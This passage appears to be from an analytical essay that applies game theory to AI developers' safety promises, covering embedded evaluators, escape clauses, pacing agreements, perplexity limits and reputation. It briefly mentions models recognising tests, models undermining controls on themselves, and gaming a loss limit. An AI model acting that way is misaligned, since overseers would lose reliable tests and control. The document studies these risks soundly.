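For the work on automated research, METR had far more access, from 12 August to 29 October. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. So even an evaluator with the private data could not say with confidence whether the rate had more than doubled.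 Some gates are hard to check because they depend on quantities that are hard to measure, and more honesty from the developer would not change that.

Readers could not check the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. By contrast, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, redacted information was not important to the conclusions except where the evaluators noted it.

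METR's right to say that something is missing partly substitutes for disclosure. Readers know that the evidence exists, so the developer can't pass for one that has none. They still can't assume the worst, because a redaction could hide either a trade secret or an embarrassing result. An evaluator that has seen the redacted material can reduce this uncertainty by saying whether the missing evidence makes the risk look higher or lower, provided the developer doesn't redact that statement too.

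Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can't block their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

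Working inside the company matters because a test just before full release comes too late for some dangers. The safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Models also often recognise when they are being tested, which weakens any gate that relies on their behaviour in tests.

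OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This directly addresses the problem of easy tests, since the evaluators judge the quality of the tests as well as the results.

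Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's pilot falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. A narrow scope does less damage if outsiders know its limits. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement.

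An evaluator that hopes the developer will renew its contract has a reason, as the developer does, to interpret ambiguous results favorably. Anthropic, for example, pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it from within, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

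None of these arrangements is known to let an evaluator stop a release, even if the evaluator is well funded and has full access. It can publish what it finds, but the developer still decides whether to pass the gate, so the report matters only if someone penalizes a breach. The report may also arrive late. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it applied to.

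## Promises that depend on what rivals do

The developer in the release game has had no competitor so far. In practice, a developer that delays a release has to guess what other companies will do in the meantime, and some safety frameworks contain promises that depend on those companies' actions.

### A rival that may release first

With the quick repair, waiting is worth 75 to the developer and releasing the faulty model at once is worth 70. Suppose now that a rival may release a similar model during the repair. If it does, some customers switch and the repaired model is worth only 55. (These numbers are invented, like the others in the game.) Immediate release brings 70 whatever the rival does, because the developer signs up those customers first. If the rival releases with chance *s*, waiting is worth

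75(1 − *s*) + 55*s* = 75 − 20*s*

The promise to delay can therefore hold only if *s* is at most 0.25, the value at which the two options are equal. If the repair takes four weeks, even one rival with a 7% chance of releasing each week is enough to break the promise, as are three rivals that each have a 10% chance of releasing at some point in the four weeks. But if the penalty for breaking the promise is above 15, the developer waits even when the rival is certain to release. The promise to withhold needed a penalty above 40.

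The rival may face the same choice. Suppose it also has a faulty model and a quick repair. The developer's payoff comes first:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 75, 75 | 55, 70 |
| **Developer releases now** | 70, 55 | 70, 70 |

In one Nash equilibrium both companies wait, and in the other both release. Both would rather wait together, but each will wait only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will.

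Announcements are more useful here than in the price war, because two developers that say they will wait, and believe each other, have no reason to break their word. An announcement is still only weak evidence that a developer will wait, because one that planned to release early would usually want its rival to wait and so might make the same announcement.

The rival affects the developer's choice only if the harm the developer would bear from a bad release is between 25 and 45, as in the example, where it is 30. Releasing the faulty model is worth 100 minus that harm, while waiting is worth 75 or 55, depending on what the rival does. The developer therefore releases regardless of the rival if the harm is below 25, and waits regardless if it is above 45.

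A rival's release can also reduce the harm that a second release would add, since attackers who already have one dangerous model gain less from another. Suppose the developer's share of the added harm falls from 30 to 10. Releasing the faulty model is then worth 90 to the developer, while finishing the repair is worth 55. But if the developer's share is again a tenth of the total, the release still adds 100 of harm and is worth 100 − 100 = 0 to society, which would prefer the repair. A developer allowed to release after a rival does would therefore do so in many cases where society would not want it to.

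### Permission to go ahead

An escape clause is wording that permits a developer in advance to relax its promise in stated circumstances, usually when a rival has gone ahead.

When METR set out the idea of policies like Anthropic's in 2023, it proposed an exception clause because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones carried on. A developer could continue building more capable models if it believed that the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

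Outsiders can hardly observe this trigger, because it is a belief. They can see a company lobby for regulation, but they can't tell when it has run out of other options. Once the trigger is met, the developer will want to continue without admitting that its work is unsafe. Suppose the admission lowers the developer's payoff by 15 through lost customers and legal trouble. A developer with a failed model and no repair then gets 70 − 15 = 55 by using the clause and 30 by withholding the model, so it uses the clause. But it gets the full 70 if it can read an ambiguous test result as a pass and never mention the clause. If the admission lowered its payoff by more than 40, the developer would never use the clause openly. Anthropic's policy had an exception for reckless rivals until February 2026, and the company rewrote the whole promise instead of relying on the exception.

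OpenAI described a narrower clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to meet four conditions:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
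- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

This trigger is much easier to observe because a release is public and outsiders can test whether the rival's safeguards stop dangerous requests. Fear that a rival will release next month does not activate OpenAI's clause. In the release game, a developer skips the repair because it expects a rival to overtake it, so the clause would not excuse the developer when it is most tempted to do so.

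After a rival's unsafe release, OpenAI would probably want to use its permission, but it might not keep to the conditions. The public acknowledgement is the easiest condition to check and would hurt OpenAI little compared with lost sales. OpenAI itself judges whether the landscape has changed and whether overall risk would rise, and it has an interest in both answers. The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so the minimum depends on the rival. Two developers with this clause could not lead each other to keep weakening their safeguards, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. A third developer with weak safeguards and no such clause could lead both to weaken theirs, and could do so again each time it weakened its own further.

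### Promises that start when rivals behave well

In Appendix A of its current policy, Anthropic makes no default promise to delay, but the competitive situation can create one. This reverses an escape clause, in which a rival's conduct cancels an existing promise. The appendix describes three scenarios. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company has found very hard to measure.

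| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead** | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| **Competitors have strong safety measures** | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
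| **General upleveling** | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement. In the first scenario, it has to establish a negative about other companies' unreleased models. Its commitment begins only when there is clear evidence of a lead, so uncertainty leaves it free to proceed. If it had instead promised to delay unless there was clear evidence that a rival was close, the same uncertainty would require it to wait.

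If Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead, it should find a short delay fairly easy to accept. The chance that a rival releases during the repair is then low, and in the release game the developer waits for a quick repair whenever that chance is below 0.25. A delay is harder to accept when the safeguards take longer than the lead lasts. Suppose the lead lasts eight weeks, the safeguards take twelve, and each week of waiting lowers the developer's payoff by 5, as in the Astra example. The developer would wait eight weeks and then be free to release the same faulty model, for a payoff of 30 instead of the 70 from immediate release. The wait would give everyone else eight weeks to prepare, but a developer that foresees the lower payoff has a reason to decide at the start that its lead is not "significant".

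The second scenario requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive or careless company is enough to prevent it. If there are five competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting good evidence about each, the scenario applies only 33% of the time. Whether Anthropic would then want to comply depends on whether those competitors have already released their models, which the policy does not mention. If competitors with strong safeguards are still holding their models back, waiting is worth 75 in the release game and immediate release 70. If they are already selling safe models while Anthropic's own safeguards are unfinished, waiting is worth only 55, and the developer would keep its promise only if breaking it carried a penalty above 15.

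The last of the three commitments is the easiest to keep. Outsiders can fairly easily see when a competitor publishes a good safeguard, which triggers the commitment, though they would struggle to verify how burdensome copying it would be for Anthropic. Anthropic gives up little by complying because it doesn't have to delay anything.

None of the scenarios covers a close race against rivals with weak safeguards, the case that worried Anthropic when it dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic says in its policy that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. If it does arise, Anthropic's main obligation is to explain its decision. When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, it must use its Risk Report to compare its abilities and safeguards with those of competitors, show how the comparison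 affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Like METR's escape clause, this requires candour and lobbying, rather than restraint, when restraint would most disadvantage the developer.

### When two firms can restrain each other

Formal work on this problem began with the fear that a race would make developers abandon restraint. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses once how much care to take, and more care slows it down. The winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. More teams, more hostility between them and, surprisingly, better information about everyone's abilities can each make disaster more likely. Better information can raise the risk because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows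 it could win by cutting corners.

Because each team chooses only once, no team can respond to what another does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competitors that can watch each other and adjust, and examines when profit-maximising firms would slow AI development to a safe pace without a government forcing them.

Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. If firms pause above the threshold, the danger lasts until the threshold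 catches up with their existing capabilities. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Before a disaster, firm *i* earns profit at the rate

e^(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ)

where *A*ᵢ is its own capability, *A*ⱼ is its rival's, and α is larger than β, which is positive. Its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, but equal progress by both raises the profits of both.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level at the safety threshold advance together at the rate safety improves. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may push ahead for a while before pausing to wait for it.

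The main result is simplest when the risk above the threshold is a constant λ. Suppose the firms start level at the threshold and discount future profits at rate *r*. For each unit of its current profit, a firm gets

1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace, and 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Both firms do better by pacing if λ exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth they would get by racing. If its rival races regardless, a firm that slows to the speed of safety gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, so it prefers to slow down alone only if λ exceeds that larger amount. These two cutoffs divide the values of λ into three regions.

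To put figures on them, take a discount rate of 30% a year, an α of 20%, a β of 10% and a safety threshold that moves half as fast as a racing firm. These rates are invented, but they keep the proportions of one of the paper's illustrations. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year. The payoffs below are multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

| Risk of disaster above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Possible outcomes |
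|---|---|---|---|
| **3% a year** | 4.35 | 4.00 | Only racing |
| **9% a year** | 3.45 | 4.00 | Racing or pacing |
| **12% a year** | 3.13 | 4.00 | Only pacing |

When the risk is low, racing is more profitable than pacing. If the firms also start level and discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome, so no pattern of threats and promises can make them pace.

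In the middle region, both firms would be better off if both paced, yet they may race anyway. In the paper's example with risk in this range, a firm with a small lead slows down until its racing rival catches up, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. As with the two developers deciding whether to wait for a repair, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

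When the risk is high, racing stops being an equilibrium. The leader causes the danger, so it gains from slowing down even when the follower does not, at least until the follower catches up. Safety still depends on the starting point. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing even in an equilibrium with pacing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the leader would be exposed to disaster in the meantime.

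In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing through a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger. Both firms pace until one of them races, and then both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. An escape clause such as "We will hold back unless others go ahead" can give the developer an excuse, but it can likewise deter the rival, provided the rival loses more from a race than it gains from a head start.

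### Progress that rivals cannot see

The threat deters only if a firm soon learns that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which a firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time before deploying it. The model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed, so a firm can race in secret for that whole period. By the time the rival finds out and begins to race too, the cheating firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

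At high risk, pacing can last however long this lag is, and at low risk it cannot last at all. In the middle region, it can last only if the lag is short enough. With the annual rates used above, the formula in the paper allows a lag of up to about six years at a 9% risk, about ten and a half months at 6%, and five months at 5.5%. A modest change in the risk can therefore determine whether the industry's normal secrecy prevents pacing from lasting.

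Better information about rivals therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it made things worse in *Racing to the Precipice*. The difference is that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they learn. They conclude that firms can benefit from binding themselves to reveal internal progress, and suggest that evaluators such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the lag.

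Several assumptions matter a great deal for these results. The disaster destroys both firms' profits forever, so they share its cost completely. In the release game, by contrast, the developer bears only 30 of an expected harm of 300. A catastrophe that hurts outsiders but leaves both companies in business would give them no reason to slow down in this model. (The paper notes that if the firms counted losses to society, they would find pacing easier.)

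The firms also agree on the size of the risk and on where the safety threshold is. One optimistic firm is enough to break this agreement. If it puts the risk at 3% when it is really 9%, it thinks racing is worth 4.35, and its rival cannot make racing safe by pausing alone. There are only two firms, and no newcomer can take the market while they wait.

The final assumption is that safety improves at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. Karnofsky argues that a company needs the most advanced models to do good safety research. If that is right, pausing also slows the threshold, which makes pacing harder to sustain. If safety improves at a tenth of racing speed instead of half, the annual risk at which pacing first becomes possible rises from 5% to 9%.

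### The proposal for common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed something close to pacing by agreement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next fragment of text is, on average, as hard as guessing between two equally likely ones. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which they measure after pretraining and before the later phases of training.

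*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to "common limits" that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

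A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Altman and Brockman do not say in their essay where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit.

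Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but he argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not capture what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (The Rupture Brief and Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general ability. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, accounts for much of the difference.

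A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". They could also use the wait to improve their training methods, as Lorica notes, and then advance quickly once the limit moved.

The evidence on how much a limit would slow progress comes from models with published weights. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models. The plausible range is 35% to 75% of the frontier rate. If this result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, halving the speed is enough only if safety advances at least half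 as fast as ability does when firms race. Otherwise the gap between ability and safety still grows, but more slowly.

Companies' published loss curves are also hard to compare, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Even on the same text, the figure depends on how a company's software divides the text into fragments. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides it into 1,000 fragments and the other into 1,300, their losses per fragment are 0.90 and 0.69. If training had to stop once loss fell below 0.70, only the second model would have to stop. Measuring loss per character on a common text would remove this difference, though the companies would have to keep that text out of their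 training data.

A company could also manipulate its score. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text worse, so it could stay within the limit while being just as dangerous. They still favour the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits, and consider a numerical limit harder to evade than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. Developers face the same choice between a numerical limit and a safety argument when they set tests for their own release stages.

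### What would make such an agreement hold

An agreement is self-enforcing if every company that signs it finds it best to comply, even without a court or regulator, given what the others would do after a breach. The common limits could be self-enforcing only if all the companies would be better off holding back together than racing together, now and at every later point. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that losing control of AI would be catastrophic. If their leaders believe this and expect their own companies to suffer too, the condition may be met. Their statements alone don't establish that, since a company that planned to race would have reason to say the same thing to get its rivals to stop.

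The companies then need to detect a breach quickly. Loss helps here because a developer knows it at the end of pretraining, before the company uses the model internally or releases it to customers. If companies reported it at that point, the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model would shrink. But the developer makes the measurement, and The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. Kaplan does suggest them, including evaluators who work inside the companies. Such evaluators cannot stop a release under current arrangements, but this agreement would not need them to, because their reports would go to rivals with a strong interest in acting on them.

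Those rivals would respond by resuming development, which is a credible but crude threat, because a company that sees another racing usually wants to race too. If there were a 5% chance every three months that a faulty measurement would trigger this response, an agreement that ends all restraint after one apparent breach would have only a 36% chance of lasting five years, even if nobody cheated. An agreement with a limited response, such as resuming development for three months and then returning to the limit, would survive mistakes better. But it would punish real cheating less, so it could hold only if the risk were higher or detection faster.

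The milestone that allows companies past a limit matters as much as the limit. Companies lose little by complying if monitoring improves quickly, because each wait is short. But if nobody finds a successor to today's monitors for years, they lose far more by waiting, and each has a growing reason to declare a lesser achievement good enough. The companies would therefore have to define the milestone as precisely as the limit and agree on who decides when someone has reached it.

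A common limit also affects the companies unequally. The leader reaches it first and loses its lead while the others catch up, much as the leader does when it pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that is far behind gives up almost nothing by signing. The agreement should be easiest to reach when the leading companies are close together, or when none of them can tell who is ahead. They are in some doubt about who is ahead because their loss curves use private scales, but to enforce a limit they would need comparable figures, which would also show which company the limit would stop first.

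## Reputation over many releases

If a company breaks an agreement, rivals can punish it by racing ahead themselves, and its customers, staff and regulators can punish it by no longer believing its promises. The threat of disbelief has no force in a game played once, because the developer has no later promises to make. But leading developers release several models a year, so a company that breaks a promise about one model soon needs people to believe its promises about the next.

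### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Selten used a repeated version of the entry game to ask whether a reputation of this kind can work. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes the game and gives its payoffs. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a potential competitor decides whether to open a shop, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. The chain earns 5 in a town where the competitor stays out. If the competitor enters, the chain earns 2 by accepting the entry and 0 by starting a price war. The competitor gets 1 by staying out, 2 by entering peacefully and 0 in a price war.

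Common sense suggests that the chain should fight the first few competitors to deter the rest. Suppose it fights seven, and the next nine stay out. With four towns still to come, it has earned 9 × 5 = 45, more than the 20 × 2 = 40 it would get by accepting every competitor.

Backward induction leads to a different result. In the 20th town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it accepts the competitor there whatever happened before. A price war in the 19th town wouldn't change that, so the chain accepts the 19th competitor too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th town and so on back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, and the chain earns 40. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that a competitor who had watched the chain fight every previous entrant would still expect it not to fight.

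Selten called this the chain-store paradox because he found deterrence more plausible than the conclusion of his own analysis. If the conclusion is right, a long series of releases doesn't help a developer's credibility when everyone knows which release will be last. At the last release, the developer would break its promise to withhold a model that fails its tests, so it would have no reputation to protect at the one before, and so on back to the first.

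### What a small doubt changes

The paradox depends on every competitor being certain of the chain's payoffs. Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) allows a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it gains from a price war even in the short run. An ordinary chain still loses in the short run by fighting, but fighting lets it pass for a strong one. If it gives way once, everyone learns that it is ordinary and all the later competitors enter.

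Even a very small chance that the chain is strong can deter entry. Suppose a competitor would lose as much in a price war as it would gain from peaceful entry, so it enters only if it thinks the chain is at least 50% likely to give way. If the chain fights anyway, competitors must at least double their estimate of the chance that it is strong. An estimate that starts at one in a thousand would exceed 100% at the tenth doubling. So only competitors among the last ten can find entry worth the risk, however many towns there are. With more than ten towns to go, competitors stay out because even an ordinary chain would fight.

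Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result when competitors instead suspect that the chain follows a fixed rule such as "always fight". In one of their examples, a chain that always fights faces at most four entries if competitors initially give that suspicion a probability of about one in a thousand, and at most 14 if they give it about one in a billion. They think such doubts are reasonable because a firm consists of many people with their own preferences, so its decisions may not all serve a single goal.

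In the release game, the equivalent of a strong chain is a principled developer, which would withhold a failed model even if it gained nothing by doing so. An ordinary developer also has a reason to withhold failed models if the audience thinks it might be principled and enough releases remain. When only one release remains after the current one, being believed again is worth at most 25 to the ordinary developer, while releasing the failed model now gains it 40, so it breaks its promise.

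A good record is therefore weaker evidence of principle than it seems. While many towns remain, competitors expect even an ordinary chain to fight, so in Kreps and Wilson's solution a price war at that stage doesn't change their estimate of whether the chain is ordinary. Likewise, an audience can't tell from promises kept early in a long series whether a developer is principled, because principled and ordinary developers behave differently only towards the end.

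### The release game without a known end

Nobody knows how many models a developer will release. Suppose that the release game, with its invented payoffs, repeats indefinitely and that everyone sees the test results. Suppose also that the audience believes the developer until the developer releases a model that failed its test, and never believes it again. The audience's threat to stop believing is credible, because a developer that nobody will ever believe again has no reason to withhold any model.

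A developer expects 57 from each release if the audience believes its promise and it keeps that promise, but only 48 if it has lost the audience's belief. Being believed is therefore worth a net 9 per release, while breaking the promise gains 40 once.

Let *w* be the weight the developer gives to the next release compared with the present one. At a weight of 0.95, a payoff of 100 from the next release counts as 95 now. After a failed test, the developer can keep its promise if

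30 + 57(*w* + *w*² + …) ≥ 70 + 48(*w* + *w*² + …)

which simplifies to 9*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 40, or *w* ≥ 40/49, about 0.816.

Kreps and Wilson's model has a cutoff of the same form. Reputation stops working if the weight on the next town is below 1/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the value of deterring one competitor divided by the cost of one price war. They derive this for *a* above 1, but substituting the release game's value of 9/40 also gives 0.816.

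The weight depends on more than the developer's patience. If each release has some chance of being the last one that matters, the developer may never get to use the reputation it has protected:

| Chance that each release is the last that matters | Weight on the next release | Value of staying believed | Does the promise hold against a gain of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.95 | 171 | Yes |
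| **10%** | 0.855 | 53 | Yes |
| **20%** | 0.76 | 28.5 | No |

The promise fails once that chance is above about 14%.

Frequent releases help. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it and the shorter the wait between uses. A developer that values next year's payoffs at 80% of this year's would break its promise if it released one model a year, because its weight would be only 0.80. With four equally valuable releases a year the weight on the next one is about 0.95, and it would keep its promise. (Patience also makes it easier for rivals to restrain each other, as Fudenberg and Koh show.)

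Outsiders also have to notice a breach. If they detect it with probability *q*, the developer's expected loss is only *q* times the value of staying believed. *q* has to be at least 0.23 at a weight of 0.95, and at least 0.75 at a weight of 0.855, which is hard to reach when the developer runs its own tests.

The audience also has to remember a breach. If it forgives the breach after three releases, the developer loses about 24 and gains 40. Even at a weight of 0.95, the audience has to withhold its belief for six releases before the loss exceeds the gain.

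All of this assumes that people initially believe the developer. Milgrom and Roberts show that in an endless version of the chain-store game, deterrence can be an equilibrium, but so can every competitor entering and the chain never fighting. If the public has already decided that AI companies don't keep their promises, a developer has no trust to lose by breaking one, and its releases will confirm that belief.

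### A model that could settle the competition

A developer may believe that one model will decide the whole contest, perhaps because it would speed up the company's research so much that no rival could catch up. The developer would then see a high chance that this release is the last that matters, and releasing the model would also be worth more. If revenue were 180 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged, breaking the promise would gain the developer 120 instead of 40. With a weight of 0.95 on each later release, staying believed is worth 171, so the developer would break its promise if it saw more than about a 30% chance that this release is the last that matters. For an ordinary model, the threshold is about 77%.

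Reputation is therefore weakest for the model that could do the most damage. If everyone can see in advance which model will be decisive, Selten's argument also applies to the releases before it. Uncertainty about when that model will arrive, or about what kind of developer is releasing it, can keep the earlier promises credible but not the last one. An audience that has seen a developer keep its promises over a dozen ordinary models should be cautious about expecting the same with a decisive one.

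The developer might still hold back. A decisive model could do more harm to the developer, and if the harm it expected to bear rose from 30 to 110, that would cancel out the extra revenue, and the gain from breaking the promise would be 40 again. The developer might also expect to need the trust of governments even after winning. It might be wrong that the model is decisive, but its choice depends on what it believes when the test fails.

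### What broken promises have cost so far

Reputation can hold developers to their promises only if they lose something by breaking them. There is more evidence on how well companies keep their commitments than on what happens to companies that break them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83.3%. On the commitment to keep model weights secure, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well but published nothing about it. Because outsiders can't distinguish that company from one that neglected security, keeping or breaking the commitment has little effect on a company's reputation. The paper recommends that companies disclose how they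 meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that companies' conduct has not improved much. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make statements about safety that differ so much from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation that their stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. Anthropic still came first in the index with a C+, a few months after it dropped its pledge to pause, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. An audience that mainly compares companies with one another will not punish a company much for retreating if its competitors are no better.

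The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, comes closest to addressing the question of the last gate. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. It lists OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as a case of evading the rules. This pattern matches what the release game predicts for promises backed only by a weak penalty. It is not an estimate of how often promises fail, because a group that looks for violations will mostly find violations, and easily kept promises attract little attention.

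The companies' losses are much harder to establish. Judging by Anthropic's revenue later in 2026, customers did not leave in large numbers after it dropped the pledge in February. Its revenue might have been even higher if it had kept the pledge, though few businesses seem likely to buy a coding tool because of a promise about hypothetical future models. Staff are more likely to care, and critics said that some people had relied on the pledge when choosing jobs. The loss may therefore be good candidates who go elsewhere, which outsiders would struggle to see.

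Breaking a promise probably carries some penalty, or Anthropic would have had little need to replace its pledge. But reputation is a weaker safeguard if people react less strongly to a revised promise than to a broken one, because a developer that expects to break its promise can revise it first and keep most of its reputation.

### Whether people reason backward

Selten's argument requires people to reason back through 20 towns, and experiments give good reason to doubt that they do. The usual test is the centipede game, in which backward induction implies that the first player should take the growing pot at once instead of passing it.

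*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reports an experiment with two pots of money, which started at 40 cents and 10 cents. A player who took the money got the larger pot and left the smaller one to the opponent. Each pass doubled both pots, and in the basic version the game ended after four passes. Each player met every opponent only once, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular person. According to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (Engineering & Science, 1994), only one of 138 subjects took the money at every opportunity. One player left with $75.00, compared with the $7.00 that following game theory would have earned.

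McKelvey and Palfrey's explanation resembles Kreps and Wilson's. If players think there is a small chance that their opponent is an altruist who will pass, a selfish player gains by passing early and taking the money later. But later experiments cast doubt on altruism as the main cause. They used a pot that did not grow and started out evenly divided, so selfish and generous players alike should have stopped at once. More than half of the games still went beyond the first move, although all ended early. The researchers could explain both sets of results by assuming that people make mistakes, know that others make them too, and make expensive mistakes less often.

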